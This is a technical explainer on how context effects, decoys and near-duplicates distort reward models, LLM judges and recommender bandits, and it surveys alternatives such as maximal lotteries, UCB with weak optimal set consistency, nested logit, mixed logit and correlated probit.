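In one example, two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three people rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats red by three votes to two, so a reward model favors blue if the dataset contains only these two colors. If the dataset also includes green, red gets seven wins (two against blue and five against green), blue gets six and green gets two, so the reward model favors red. Everyone ranks green just below red, so it acts as a slightly worse copy that red always beats.

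A maximal lottery avoids this. It assigns each possible response a probability so that a response drawn from it wins at least as often as it loses against a response drawn using any other probabilities. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the lottery always picks that response. In the example, it picks blue whether or not green is in the dataset.

The lottery also handles cycles and duplicates. For the three responses in Procaccia and colleagues' example, it picks a and c each about 42 percent of the time and b about 15 percent. Adding a copy of c splits c's 42 percent between the two copies and leaves the probabilities of a and b unchanged.

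Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, an existing family of training methods, approximates maximal lotteries. These methods train a language model to write responses that people prefer to a competing model's, instead of responses with high individual scores. They tested one such method on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 artificial comparisons between color names. Standard training produced blue when the data covered two colors and red when they covered three, while the Nash method produced blue both times. When the preferences formed a perfect cycle, standard training settled on one color, while the Nash method produced each color about a third of the time.

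Choosing between one-word answers is much easier than ranking long responses, so the test mainly confirms the theory. It's also debatable whether blue is the better answer, since two of the five people rank it last and nobody ranks red last. A maximal lottery also doesn't help people with strong minority interests. In the college example, it would always leave out the Pell Grant, because 80 percent of users prefer answers without it.

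#### A defense of standard training

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why standard reward learning succeeds despite these flaws. The paper notes that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair, so every recorded result is 100 to 0. It proves that if one response wins all its recorded comparisons, the reward model gives it the highest score.

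This is weaker than it may sound because the theorem is about the recorded winner, which may not be the population's favorite. In the color example, blue would beat each of the other colors with 60 percent support. If a different randomly chosen person judged each pair, blue would win both of its recorded comparisons only 36 percent of the time.

Xiao and colleagues also suggest collecting several judgments of each pair and training only on the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat by a majority, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. This puts blue first in the color example. But duplicates can still change the ranking. In the cycle of a, b and c, each response beats one other, so all three tie. Adding a copy of c gives b a second win and puts it first.

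### How firm annotators' preferences are

The experiments with Oppenheimer, Paris and color names all used simulated preferences. Research with human annotators raises a more basic doubt about whether people have a settled preference for the reward model to learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

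One study looked for inconsistent annotators in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would tend to cancel out, so this suggests that the inconsistent annotators' ratings leaned in a particular direction. But removing people also changes whose values the data represent, so some of the shift may reflect real differences of opinion.

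*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a related experiment in which participants chose between photographs of faces, and experimenters then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. Participants noticed at the time in only 13 percent of cases, and many confidently explained a choice they had not made. The paper adapts this test to people who annotate chatbot responses.

Neither line of research measures whether a third response changes the odds between two others. But decoys have the most influence on people without a strong preference, so context effects should be largest for subtle or value-laden comparisons and smallest when one response is plainly wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect ordinary reward learning to work reasonably well for clear differences in quality. A developer could test this by giving annotators the same two responses with different, randomly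 chosen third responses, and repeating some sets unchanged to measure ordinary inconsistency.

### Models that judge several options at once

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge responses. When a model reads several responses in one prompt, each response can affect how it judges the others. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this with two Llama 3 models in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. Each model ranked responses A and B together with a third response, C, and then ranked A and B again with D in place of C. When the third response came last, changing it reversed the ranking of A and B in 7.1 percent of cases for the larger model and 10.5 percent for the smaller one. When it came first, the figures were 13.5 and 17.0 percent. Many of these pairs may have been nearly tied, but a judge that gave each response a fixed score would not have reversed any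 of them.

One remedy is to have the judge score each response separately. In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues made a judge's rejected response more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. The judges switched to the altered response in about 35 percent of cases when they compared the two responses directly, but in only about 9 percent when they scored each one alone. But judges may miss small, real differences when they see only one response at a time.

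Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured both the instability and the drawbacks of removing it. They studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The main tasks were to identify what a customer wanted from a bank or a digital assistant, so the correct answer did not depend on anyone's tastes. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before making nearly 300,000 calls to the model.

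For each text, the experiment compared the odds of the correct answer over the most tempting wrong one, with and without a third option. The analysis focused on the quarter or so of texts where both answers had at least a 5 percent chance. After subtracting the slight variation between identical calls, every kind of added option still changed the odds, typically by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.7. Even an unrelated news topic that received almost no probability had an effect. The effect grew with the length of the list, reaching a factor of about 2.8 with 255 options.

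These changes rarely altered the final answer. Across all the banking questions, an added option changed Jev's top choice in 5 to 6 percent of cases, or 15 percent when it paraphrased the wrong answer. The changes matter more to a company that acts only when a probability passes a threshold, since a threshold that works for one list may be wrong for another.

The paraphrases also show that some dependence on the set is useful. They put Jev in the position of the commuter who finds a blue bus beside the red one:

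| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 66% | 34% | – |
| After adding it | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| After adding it, if IIA held and the paraphrase were an exact copy | 49% | 26% | 26% |

Jev took nearly all of the paraphrase's probability from the wrong answer, as it should, but it didn't split that probability equally between the two wordings.

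Rajput and colleagues then asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The odds became almost perfectly stable, but choosing the option with the most confident "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69 percent, compared with 85 percent for the list.

Kev-4B, which scores each option without seeing the others, showed a similar trade-off. On the harder texts, it was slightly more accurate than Jev with two options (75 percent against 73) but less accurate with 255 options, most of them irrelevant (58 percent against 63). Kev-4B kept the odds between any two answers almost constant, but every added paraphrase of a wrong answer took probability from the correct one.

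## How a recommender can find the best set without consistent preferences

A recommender that keeps a single estimate for each item can't account for the other items on the page, and neither can Kev-4B when it scores options one at a time. But a recommender also keeps collecting clicks from sets it picks itself. Under the right conditions, this is enough for it to find the best set even when the items have no consistent ranking.

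Programmers used such methods before anyone could explain why they worked. Yang and colleagues give the example of Sparring, a closely related algorithm from 2014. The standard proofs assume that every item has a fixed expected reward, which its average click rate approaches as clicks accumulate. An item has no such fixed value if its reward depends on the other items in the set.

### One optimistic estimate per item

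The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm gives each item an estimate that is deliberately a little too high. With n items, k slots and a planned total of T rounds, it works like this:

1. Set every item's estimate to infinity, so that each item appears at least once.
2. In each round, show the k items with the highest estimates, breaking ties at random.
3. For each item on the page, add 1 to its number of appearances N and add its reward to its running total C.
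4. Change the estimates of those items to C/N + √(α log T / N), and leave the other estimates as they are.

C/N is the item's average reward so far, and the square root is an allowance for that average being low by chance. The constant α is normally 2. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the allowance is 0.43 after 100 appearances and 0.14 after 1,000. An item has a high estimate because its average reward is high or because it has appeared few times, so showing it either yields a high reward or corrects the estimate.

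The algorithm doesn't record which items appeared together. In the camera shop, this would be a serious flaw if the algorithm showed all sets equally often, because the generic camera has the highest average over all sets but doesn't belong in the best one. Instead, as the estimates fall, the algorithm shows the keyboard and the shoes less and less, so the generic camera appears more often beside the brands, where it earns less. Beside any two brands, it earns 0.05 less than the third brand would in its place (0.20 against Sony's 0.25, for example). When Yang and colleagues simulated the shop for 3,000 rounds, all six estimates fell together at first, and then Nikon's and Canon's separated from the rest.

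### Weak optimal set consistency

Yang and colleagues identified a condition under which the algorithm works in general. Let S* be the best set. Weak optimal set consistency requires that for every item a in S*, and every other set S of the same size that contains a,

Q_S(a) ≥ Q_S*(a)

In words, no item in the best set would earn less in a different set. The idea is that the best set has the strongest competition, so its items should earn at least as much in any other set.

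The condition does not directly limit the rewards of items outside the best set. In the camera shop, it amounts to 27 inequalities, because each of the three brands appears in nine sets besides the best one. All 27 hold with equality, since each brand's reward is the same in every set. The generic camera's reward can vary between 0.20 and 0.83 without affecting any of them.

Strong consistent preferences always satisfy weak optimal set consistency. If there is one ranking, the best set is the top k items, and we can turn it into any other set by replacing its items one at a time with lower-ranked ones. By the second clause of the strong definition, no replacement lowers the reward of the remaining items. The condition therefore covers fixed rewards, the logit model, and random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise. This is visible in the logit formula, because the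 best set has the largest denominator.

### How much reward the algorithm loses

For rewards between 0 and 1, Yang and colleagues prove that the algorithm's expected regret over T rounds is at most of order

min( k³ n log T / ε, k² √(n T log T) )

Here ε is the gap in value between the best set and the next best. In the camera shop it is 0.05 (0.90 against 0.85). Only the first expression depends on the gap, and it gets smaller as the gap grows. Both expressions grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. Doubling the rounds from one million to two million raises the first expression by 5 percent and the second by 45 percent.

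Yang and colleagues note in their 2021 version that, without any assumption, no guarantee can be better than order n^k. With a catalog of n = 100 films and rows of k = 5, there are more than 75 million possible sets, while k³n is only 12,500.

They also prove that any algorithm whose regret grows slowly on every problem of this type must have regret of at least order n log T / ε on some of them. This lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of k³, which is 27 for three slots and 1,000 for ten. The lower bound may be too low, because its proof uses items with fixed rewards, which have a consistent ranking. The 2021 version says a similar proof doesn't fully capture how hard the problem is.

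These results describe how regret grows but give little information about its size in a particular shop. With the constants from the proof, the upper bound for the camera shop exceeds the worst possible loss until the shop has served millions of customers. In the simulation, the recommender started to separate the brands after only a few thousand customers.

### Why the best items end up on the page

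The proof first shows that the estimates of the best items stay high. Except in rare cases of bad luck, an item's estimate is at least the average of its expected rewards in the sets where it appeared. Under weak optimal set consistency, each of those rewards is at least the item's expected reward in the best set. So, except in those rare cases, Nikon's estimate is at least 0.35, Canon's is at least 0.30, and Sony's is at least 0.25.

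Next, the other estimates sink together. An item's estimate changes only while the item is on the page. If it falls too far, the item leaves the page and its estimate stays fixed until the others have fallen as far. Yang and colleagues track this with a water level, defined as the lowest estimate of any item shown so far. Every item off the page has an estimate at or just below this level. Once the level drops below 0.35, Nikon's estimate stays above it and Nikon appears on every page. The same happens for Canon once the level drops below 0.30, and for Sony below 0.25.

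The remaining step is to show that the level can't stay high for long. While it is above 0.35, the three estimates on the page add up to more than 1.05, but no set is worth more than 0.90. The difference, at least 0.15 per round, must come from the allowances for bad luck. When the level is between 0.25 and 0.30, the estimates add up to more than 0.90 and a wrong set is worth at most 0.85, so at least 0.05 must still come from the allowances for every wrong set.

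The allowances can't do this indefinitely because they shrink as items appear more often. Over t rounds, their total grows only like √(k n t log T), while the total needed grows like ε t. The two are equal when t is of order k n log T / ε², which limits how often the algorithm can show wrong sets. Adding up the losses from those rounds gives the regret bound.

### Tests in simulated environments

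Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm in four simulated environments:

| Environment | Items | Slots | Possible sets | One consistent ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit model | 20 | 10 | 184,756 | Yes |
| Random utility with independent normal noise | 20 | 5 | 15,504 | Yes |
| Preference matrix | 10 | 2 | 45 | No |
| Random rewards that satisfy the weak condition | 10 | 5 | 252 | Not required |

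The researchers designed the preference matrix so that an item outside the best pair has a higher average reward than either item in it. Items 1 and 2 form the best pair, with rewards of 0.47 and 0.45 that total 0.92, while every other pair totals 0.90. Item 3 earns 0.675 beside any of the seven weaker items but only 0.425 beside item 1 or item 2. Averaged over all partners, it earns 0.62, while items 1 and 2 earn about 0.54 each. Items 4, 5 and 6 also form a cycle, in which each beats one of the other two by 0.60 to 0.30.

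The UCB algorithm had the lowest regret in all four environments, averaged over five runs. The other two algorithms were an exploration–exploitation algorithm built for the logit model and Stagewise Elimination, which is built for random utility models. Both did fairly well in the environments that matched their assumptions. Where preferences were inconsistent, Stagewise Elimination discarded an item that belonged to the best set, and from then on it lost reward at a constant rate. The UCB algorithm avoids this because it never discards an item permanently, so an item that leaves the page can return once the other estimates have fallen.

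No real users took part in these tests, and all four environments satisfy weak optimal set consistency by design. The results support the theory when this condition holds, but they don't show whether real click rates satisfy it or what happens when they don't.

### Where the condition fails

Nobody can check the condition in advance, because it refers to the best set, which the recommender doesn't yet know. The condition is also false in some common situations.

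#### Look-alikes

The condition allows substitution only if the items that lose reward from it are outside the best set, like the generic camera. Yang and colleagues describe the best set as the most competitive one, which makes sense when items differ only in quality. When some items are near-duplicates, the best set is often a varied one whose items compete least with each other.

Suppose a travel app can show two options, and 75 percent of its users want a bus of either color while 25 percent want a car. If the app shows both buses, 37.5 percent of users choose each one, for a total of 75 percent. If it shows one bus and the car, 75 percent choose the bus and 25 percent choose the car, for a total of 100 percent, so this is the best set. Users choose the bus twice as often in this set as they do when it appears with the other bus, so the condition fails.

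The algorithm fails too. Neither bus ever averages much less than 0.375, and the car never averages much more than 0.25, so the app eventually shows two buses and turns away a quarter of its users. More data would only reinforce this mistake. With a 60 percent majority, the algorithm couldn't settle on two buses, because each would average 0.30 beside the other and the car would average 0.40. With exact duplicates and two slots, this failure occurs when the majority is larger than two thirds.

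Real look-alikes usually have weaker effects. In Nguyen's search logs, making a product more distinctive by one standard deviation raised its odds of a click by only about 3 percent. Violations that small would matter mainly when two pages are almost equally good.

#### Complements

Items that help each other also violate the condition. In this invented example, a shop has two slots, and customers can click more than one item:

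| Items shown | Click rates | Value of the page |
|---|---|---|
| Printer and matching ink | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Printer and desk lamp | 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Matching ink and desk lamp | 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.50 |

The printer and the ink form the best page, but each earns less when the other is missing. The lamp's average stays near 0.40, which is more than the printer or the ink earns on any page. So once the allowances for bad luck are small, the lamp always has a slot, and the shop never shows the best page again, losing 0.20 per round.

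Complements are common in shops. *Online Dynamic Pricing of Complementary Products* (2025) credits Mulhern and Leone with the first empirical evidence, in 1991, that retailers can do better by pricing related products together. Even a shop that knows exactly how its products interact may struggle to find the best set. *A Markovian Approach for Cross-Category Complementarity in Choice Modeling* (2025) cites a proof that, in one model of these interactions, finding the best set is NP-hard even when customers buy at most two products, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

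#### Decoys

A decoy can violate the condition by drawing choices away from an item in the best set. In Simonson's experiment, the more economical car's share fell from 61 to 33 percent when students also saw a decoy inferior to the smoother car. If the best page has the two cars and a neutral third item, replacing that item with the decoy could make people choose the economical car less often than they do on the best page. This may do little lasting harm, because hardly anyone clicks on the decoy, so the algorithm will soon show it less.

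The algorithm does worse in the reverse case, where a decoy belongs in the best set because it leads many more people to buy the target. The algorithm will drop the decoy because it scores each item only by that item's own clicks, not by the clicks it brings to other items.

#### A check after the algorithm settles

A service can look for such mistakes by occasionally replacing one item on its chosen page and comparing the total reward of the two pages. Replacing one of the buses with the car would raise the total from 0.75 to 1.00, and replacing the lamp with the ink would raise it from 0.50 to 0.70. A page of three items chosen from six has only nine such replacements. The check would miss a pair of complements if both were off the page, because neither adds much reward without the other.

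### When the scoring formula is slightly wrong

A recommender with a large catalog must estimate the rewards of items it has rarely shown. C2UCB, the algorithm that Yang, Sen and Sanghavi studied, estimates each item's reward as a weighted sum of its d features, then adds an allowance for uncertainty.

C2UCB can lose kT/2 in reward over a long enough run, even if the true rewards are always within a tiny amount δ of its formula. The researchers' construction shows how this happens. In a version with simple numbers, an item's reward is its first feature minus its second, to within 0.02.

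- In the first half of the run, all items are alike. Their features are (0.01, 0) in odd rounds and (0, 0.01) in even rounds, so the formula gives rewards of 0.01 and −0.01. The misfit reverses the signs, and the algorithm learns weights of about −1 and +1 instead of +1 and −1.
- In the second half, some items have features (1, 0) and are worth 1 each, while the others have features (0.01, 0.01) and are worth nothing. The algorithm expects −1 from the valuable items, so it fills all k slots with worthless ones.

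The worthless items give no reward, as the algorithm predicts, so the feedback never corrects its error and it loses k per round for T/2 rounds. A tiny misfit can cause such a large loss because the algorithm learned its weights from items with tiny features and then applied them to items with features 100 times as large.

The corrected algorithm, MC2UCB, adds a further allowance for the largest error that past misfits could have caused in each item's estimate. Misfit then adds regret of at most order kδ√d T, ignoring logarithmic factors. This regret still grows with every round, but it is now proportional to the misfit. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case if the catalog is too large to try every item.

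MC2UCB requires δ as an input. If δ is unknown, a second method runs several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess for δ. It favors the copies with the highest rewards and drops any copy whose rewards fall too far below what its guess implies. This raises the regret bound only by logarithmic factors.

In a simulation with 100 items and three slots, the researchers added 2 points to the rewards of ten items that the formula ranked low. This changed the best set completely. C2UCB settled on the wrong set, while both corrected versions adapted to the change.

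For a more realistic test, they used MovieLens, a collection of more than a million ratings of 3,952 films by 6,040 people. They derived 16 features for each film from the ratings of 5,740 users, then recommended 30 films at a time to each of the other 300. A recommendation counted as a success if the user had rated the film 4 or 5. The corrected algorithm did slightly better than C2UCB on the original data, and much better when the feedback in the first 25 rounds reflected a different, randomly generated taste.

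The test used stored ratings, so a film counted as a success or a failure regardless of the other 29 films on the page. It shows that the corrected algorithm can recover from misleading early feedback, but not how it performs when users' choices depend on the other films shown.

### One item that is best in every set

*Choice Bandits* (Agarwal, Johnson and Agarwal, 2020) assumes instead that there is one item, the generalized Condorcet winner, that people choose more often than any other item in every set that contains it. The order of the remaining items can change freely from set to set. The logit model and other random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise satisfy this assumption if a single item has the highest score.

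The camera shop has no such item, because the ranking of Nikon and the generic camera depends on the third item. In the printer example, the lamp earns more than its companion on every page where it appears, but the best page doesn't include it. Knowing the best single item therefore doesn't necessarily help a recommender fill several slots.

Agarwal and colleagues also have a different goal. For each item on the page, they measure how much more often people would choose the best item than that item if the best item were shown too. They define regret as the sum of these differences, so it is zero only when the best item appears alone or with equally popular items. In one of their examples, the best item gets 51 percent of choices in every set and the others share the rest equally. The regret is 0.02 when the best item is shown with one other item and 1.55 when it is shown with four others.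 This measure suits a service that wants to identify a single winner, such as the best of several ranking programs, but not one that needs to fill ten slots.

The Winner Beats All algorithm keeps a record for each pair of items instead of each set. It chooses as its anchor the item that currently seems to beat the most others, and shows the anchor with items it seems to beat. It then counts how often people choose each of those items instead of the anchor. The algorithm drops items when there is strong evidence against them, but they can return later.

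Combining these counts across sets would normally require IIA. Agarwal and colleagues need a weaker assumption because they rely only on comparisons that involve the best item. The odds in those comparisons can vary from set to set, but they always favor the best item, so the combined count must favor it too. For fixed differences in popularity, the regret grows at most like n² log n + n log T. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order n log T in the worst case.

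The algorithm had lower regret than MaxMin-UCB on simulated choices from all eight models tested. Five were invented models with 100 items each, and three were derived from sushi preferences and votes in two Irish elections. Two of the eight were logit models, the kind MaxMin-UCB was designed for.

The regret of Winner Beats All isn't directly comparable to that of the UCB algorithm, because the two papers measure different losses. *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* finds that subtle changes in what a recommender observes or is rewarded for can greatly change how fast it can learn.

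### Recent work on learning what to show

According to *Data-Driven Dynamic Assortment in Online Platforms* (2026), "the vast majority of papers" on learning what to offer customers with unknown preferences use the logit model. That paper also uses it, for both the customers and the sellers on a platform. Earlier logit algorithms unrealistically required that picking nothing be at least as likely as picking any given item. Saha and Gaillard removed this requirement, but their main results still assume logit choices.

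Other researchers have dropped the single score but still look for one winning item. *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (2024) discusses the drawbacks of assuming that there is a Condorcet winner, an item that beats every other in pairwise comparisons. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) points out that MSLR-WEB10k, a dataset for ranking search results, has no Condorcet winner. Any item that is best in every set must also win every pairwise comparison, so the assumption of Agarwal and colleagues also fails on that dataset.

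Both papers also discuss the Borda winner, the item with the highest Borda count. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* covers the search for either kind of winner. A Borda winner always exists, but which item wins can depend on the rest of the catalog, just as near-duplicates can change a reward model's ranking.

*Preference is More than Comparisons* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2026) uses similarity between items to learn from fewer comparisons. When a user compares two items, the algorithm also treats the answer as evidence about similar items. It needs no formula for scores, but it assumes that each pair has fixed choice probabilities and that a Condorcet winner exists. Users see only two items at a time, so the method doesn't address the effect of a third item.

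Another approach is to run experiments before choosing a set. *The Value of Experiments in Assortment Optimization* (2026) designs experiments to improve the final choice of what to offer, rather than to estimate a choice model's parameters as accurately as possible. It also describes a 2025 method that selects sets without fitting a choice model, using partial preference orders inferred from past purchases. That method can avoid the logit formula, but it still relies on customers having preference orders.

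## Models in which an item's value depends on the set

A recommender can sometimes find a good page of items without predicting every choice, but a developer still needs a formula to predict what people will pick from a new set. The alternatives to the logit formula differ in how many choice patterns they can represent. Some keep a fixed average score for each item and let likings for similar items rise and fall together. Others let an item's score depend on the other items in the set. Models that can represent more patterns need more data.

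### Nested logit

The nested logit model sorts items into groups of similar items, which economists call nests. In the version that Kovach and Tserenjigmid analyze, each item a has a positive weight w_a, which plays the role of exp(v_a) in the logit formula. Let W_g be the total weight of the items on offer from group g. If item a belongs to group g, then

P(a|S) = W_g^L / (sum of W_h^L over every group h on offer) × w_a / W_g

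The left-hand fraction is the chance of picking the group, and w_a / W_g is the chance of picking the item within it. L is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ between groups. Adding a second item of equal weight to a one-item group doubles W_g but multiplies the group's attraction by only 2^L.

Suppose a car and two buses all have a weight of 1, and the buses form one group. Either bus ties with the car when it runs alone. When both run, their joint share is 2^L / (2^L + 1):

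| L | Both buses together | Each bus | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| close to 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

With L = 1 the model is the ordinary logit model, and as L approaches 0 the buses become perfect substitutes. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (Aboutaleb, Ben-Akiva and Jaillet, 2020) gives a covariance formula which implies that the random terms of the two buses have a correlation of 1 − L², or 0.75 when L = 0.5. With normal random terms and the same correlation, the car's share would be 42.0 percent, so the shape of the distribution hardly matters here.

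The model needs n − 1 scores and one value of L for each group. Groups can contain smaller groups, but Aboutaleb and colleagues prove that n items can form at most n − 2 groups of two or more, not counting the whole catalog. For twenty items, the model therefore needs at most 37 numbers.

Pairwise choices can sometimes reveal L. *DeepHalo* (L. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented drinks market in which people choose Pepsi over Coke 98 percent of the time but split evenly between either cola and 7-Up. Pepsi's weight must be 49 times Coke's, so their odds against 7-Up should differ by a factor of 49^L. The odds are equal, so L must be close to 0. The same comparison can't reveal L for two equally popular buses, because their odds against the car are equal whatever L is.

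Nested logit can't represent negative correlations, such as when people who like one film tend to dislike another. When L is between 0 and 1, it is a random utility model, so it also can't represent the attraction effect. Kovach and Tserenjigmid note that some researchers allow L to exceed 1, which can make the model violate regularity. With L = 2, a bus that gets 10 percent of choices as the only bus gets 15 percent when an identical second bus is added. But this doesn't explain decoys believably, because a rarely chosen decoy adds almost nothing to its group's weight. To reproduce the smoother car's gain in Simonson's experiment, where the decoy got only about 5 percent of choices, L would need to be about 15.

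### Finding the groups

Aboutaleb and colleagues write that the choice of groups is often ad hoc, even though it affects the other estimates. Researchers usually compare a few groupings that seem sensible. Trying every possible grouping works only for small catalogs, since there are 877 ways to divide seven items into groups and about 52 trillion ways to divide 20.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid's shortcut for grouping items uses the fact that the odds of choosing one item over another in the same group are the same in every set containing both. For each pair of items, a program measures how much the log odds vary between sets, and treats the two as similar if the variation is below a threshold. Raising the threshold merges more items, producing at most n consistent groupings of n items to compare. In simulations with six items in two groups, the method found the correct grouping in every trial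 when the errors in the shares were small, and in 391 of 400 trials when they were largest. However, the simulated data included every possible set of the six items, which real records seldom do.

Aboutaleb and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that the right grouping depends on the features in the scoring formula. The random terms contain whatever the formula leaves out. If some commuters like to read on the way to work and the formula ignores this, the two buses will have correlated random terms. Adding a feature for being able to read could remove much of the correlation, and the buses might no longer need their own group. Aboutaleb and colleagues therefore search for the groups and the feature weights together. Their program recovered the true groups in simulated data, and they applied it to a survey of travel choices in Massachusetts.

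Some items belong in more than one group, such as a tour that shares its destination with one rival and its travel agency with another. Cross-nested logit handles this by letting each item belong partly to several groups. But Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that this model has no testable implications unless the groups and parameters are restricted. Without such restrictions, a good fit is not evidence that the groups are real.

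### Mixed logit

The mixed logit model assumes that each person follows a logit formula but that scores differ between people. If a share m_t of the population belongs to type t, and type t gives item a the score v_ta, then

P(a|S) = sum over types t of m_t × exp(v_ta) / (sum of exp(v_tb) over every item b in S)

Suppose 60 percent of commuters give each bus a score of 5 and the car 0, while the other 40 percent give the car 5 and each bus 0. When only the red bus runs, 59.9 percent of commuters choose it over the car. When both buses run, each gets 30.2 percent and the car gets 39.7 percent. IIA holds for each type of commuter but not for the population. Many applied models replace the types with a continuous distribution of tastes, such as how much each person minds an extra minute of travel. Train writes that the choice probabilities are easy to simulate and that the tastes need not follow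 a normal distribution.

McFadden and Train proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit model can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. But a particular mixed logit model may be inflexible if its scores use too few features. Suppose three calculators have 8, 16 and 24 functions, and their repair risks also rise in equal steps. If everyone's score is a weighted sum of these two features, the middle calculator's score is always the average of the other two. The logit formula then gives it at most a third of the choices, and averaging over people can't raise that limit. Yet 48 percent of Simonson's students chose the 16-function calculator when the others had 8 and 24. An analyst can remove the limit by giving each calculator its own score or adding squared features, but then has more numbers to estimate.

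It can be hard to tell from choices how many types there are. If half of commuters are riders and half are drivers, every pair of items splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* cites a 2018 result that learning even an equal mixture of two logit types requires choices from sets of two different sizes. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) gives a method for types of unequal size. That method requires larger sets and on the order of n³ times as many choices as the method for equal types.

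### Correlated probit

In the correlated probit model, the utilities of all items follow a joint normal distribution. Each item *a* has an average utility μ_a, and the correlation between two items' utilities can be positive or negative. When Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted such a model to Netflix ratings, they found a correlation of 0.56 between *Spider-Man* and its sequel and −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*.

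Choices depend only on differences between utilities, and the overall scale is arbitrary. For n items, this leaves n − 1 numbers for the averages and n(n − 1)/2 − 1 for the variances and correlations. With 20 items, the total is 208.

#### Why pairs are not enough

In this model, the probability of choosing a over b is

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / s_ab)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s_ab is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. A pairwise choice probability determines the ratio of the average difference to s_ab, but not either quantity alone.

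The earlier example with equal averages was the simplest case, because every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any averages and correlations among three or more items, infinitely many other combinations produce exactly the same pairwise probabilities. This is plausible because, with 20 items, the model has 208 unknown numbers but there are only 190 pairs.

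The missing information can matter a lot for larger sets. Suppose people choose either bus over the car 60 percent of the time. When all three are available, the car gets 40 percent of choices if the buses are identical, but only about 24 percent if all three utilities are independent.

The problem arises when the data give only the overall result for each pair. Having several answers from the same person helps. If commuters compare the car with each bus while their tastes stay fixed, the share who pick the car both times equals the car's share when all three are on offer. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) describes earlier research that used several comparisons from each user to learn mixtures of preferences.

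#### Why choices from three are enough

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use rankings to prove that sets of three are enough, but annotators don't have to give full rankings, because best-of-three and pairwise choices together determine the ranking probabilities. The probability of the ranking a, b, c equals the probability that b beats c in a pair minus the probability that b is chosen from all three.

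The proof is geometric. With three items, only two differences between utilities matter, so each person is a point on a plane and the population is an oval cloud of points. For each pair of items, the people who value both equally lie on a line through the origin. These three lines cut the plane into six slices, and each slice contains the people with one ranking.

1. The pairwise probabilities show how far the center of the cloud is from each line, measured in standard deviations.
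2. After a stretch of the plane that makes the cloud round, the share of people between two lines depends on the angle between those lines. The ranking probabilities therefore reveal the angles.
3. The distances and angles determine the center and shape of the original cloud, up to an overall scale.
4. For larger catalogs, overlapping sets of three share a pair of items. The spread of the difference between those two items puts all the sets on the same scale.

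To estimate every number to within ε, their method needs on the order of n²/ε² rankings of three items, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they show that no method can avoid the n² factor. The bound for their method also contains the 24th power of 1/γ, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking. This factor is about 5 × 10^18 even in the best case, where all six rankings are equally common, so the bound is not a practical guide to sample size.

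#### Results on real data

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the models on ratings and rankings of sushi, jokes and films. They used a user's ranking of four items to predict which of two others the user would prefer. The probit model trained on sets of three usually did better than the one trained on pairs, by up to 5 percentage points. But its median accuracy matched the ordinary logit model's to the nearest point in 14 of 16 comparisons. It did 2 points better on one test of sushi rankings (68 against 66 percent) and 1 point worse on another test. The researchers call the improvement over logit "modest" and explain that average popularity has a strong effect in these datasets.

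The correlations were more useful for choosing a menu. A random utility model can value a menu by the expected utility of each person's favorite item on it. If two items have an average utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the pair is worth 0.56 when their utilities are independent, 0.18 when the correlation is 0.9, and 0 when the utilities are identical. Under the logit model, the best menu of two kinds of sushi was two kinds of tuna. Under the probit model trained on sets of three, it was one of those tunas and sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate. More people in the test group found their favorite on the second menu. Pairwise accuracy would not measure most of this benefit.

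### What happens when one item improves

Steenburgh (2008), in *The Invariant Proportion of Substitution Property (IPS) of Discrete-Choice Models*, argues that nested logit and correlated probit still imply implausible substitution. The example has three laptops:

| Laptop | Weight | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 lb | 2.0 GHz |
| B | 5 lb | 2.7 GHz |
| C | 7 lb | 3.4 GHz |

In these models, the shares of B's new buyers that come from A and C are the same whichever of B's features improves. If 70 percent come from A after a small reduction in weight, 70 percent also come from A after a small increase in speed. One would instead expect most new buyers to come from A when B becomes lighter, because that makes it more like A, and more to come from C when B becomes faster.

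This happens because weight and speed affect choices only through B's score. A given rise in the score has the same effect whichever feature caused it, and the correlations between the laptops stay fixed when their features change. Nested logit and probit therefore work well when a similar item is added, but not when an existing item becomes more similar to another.

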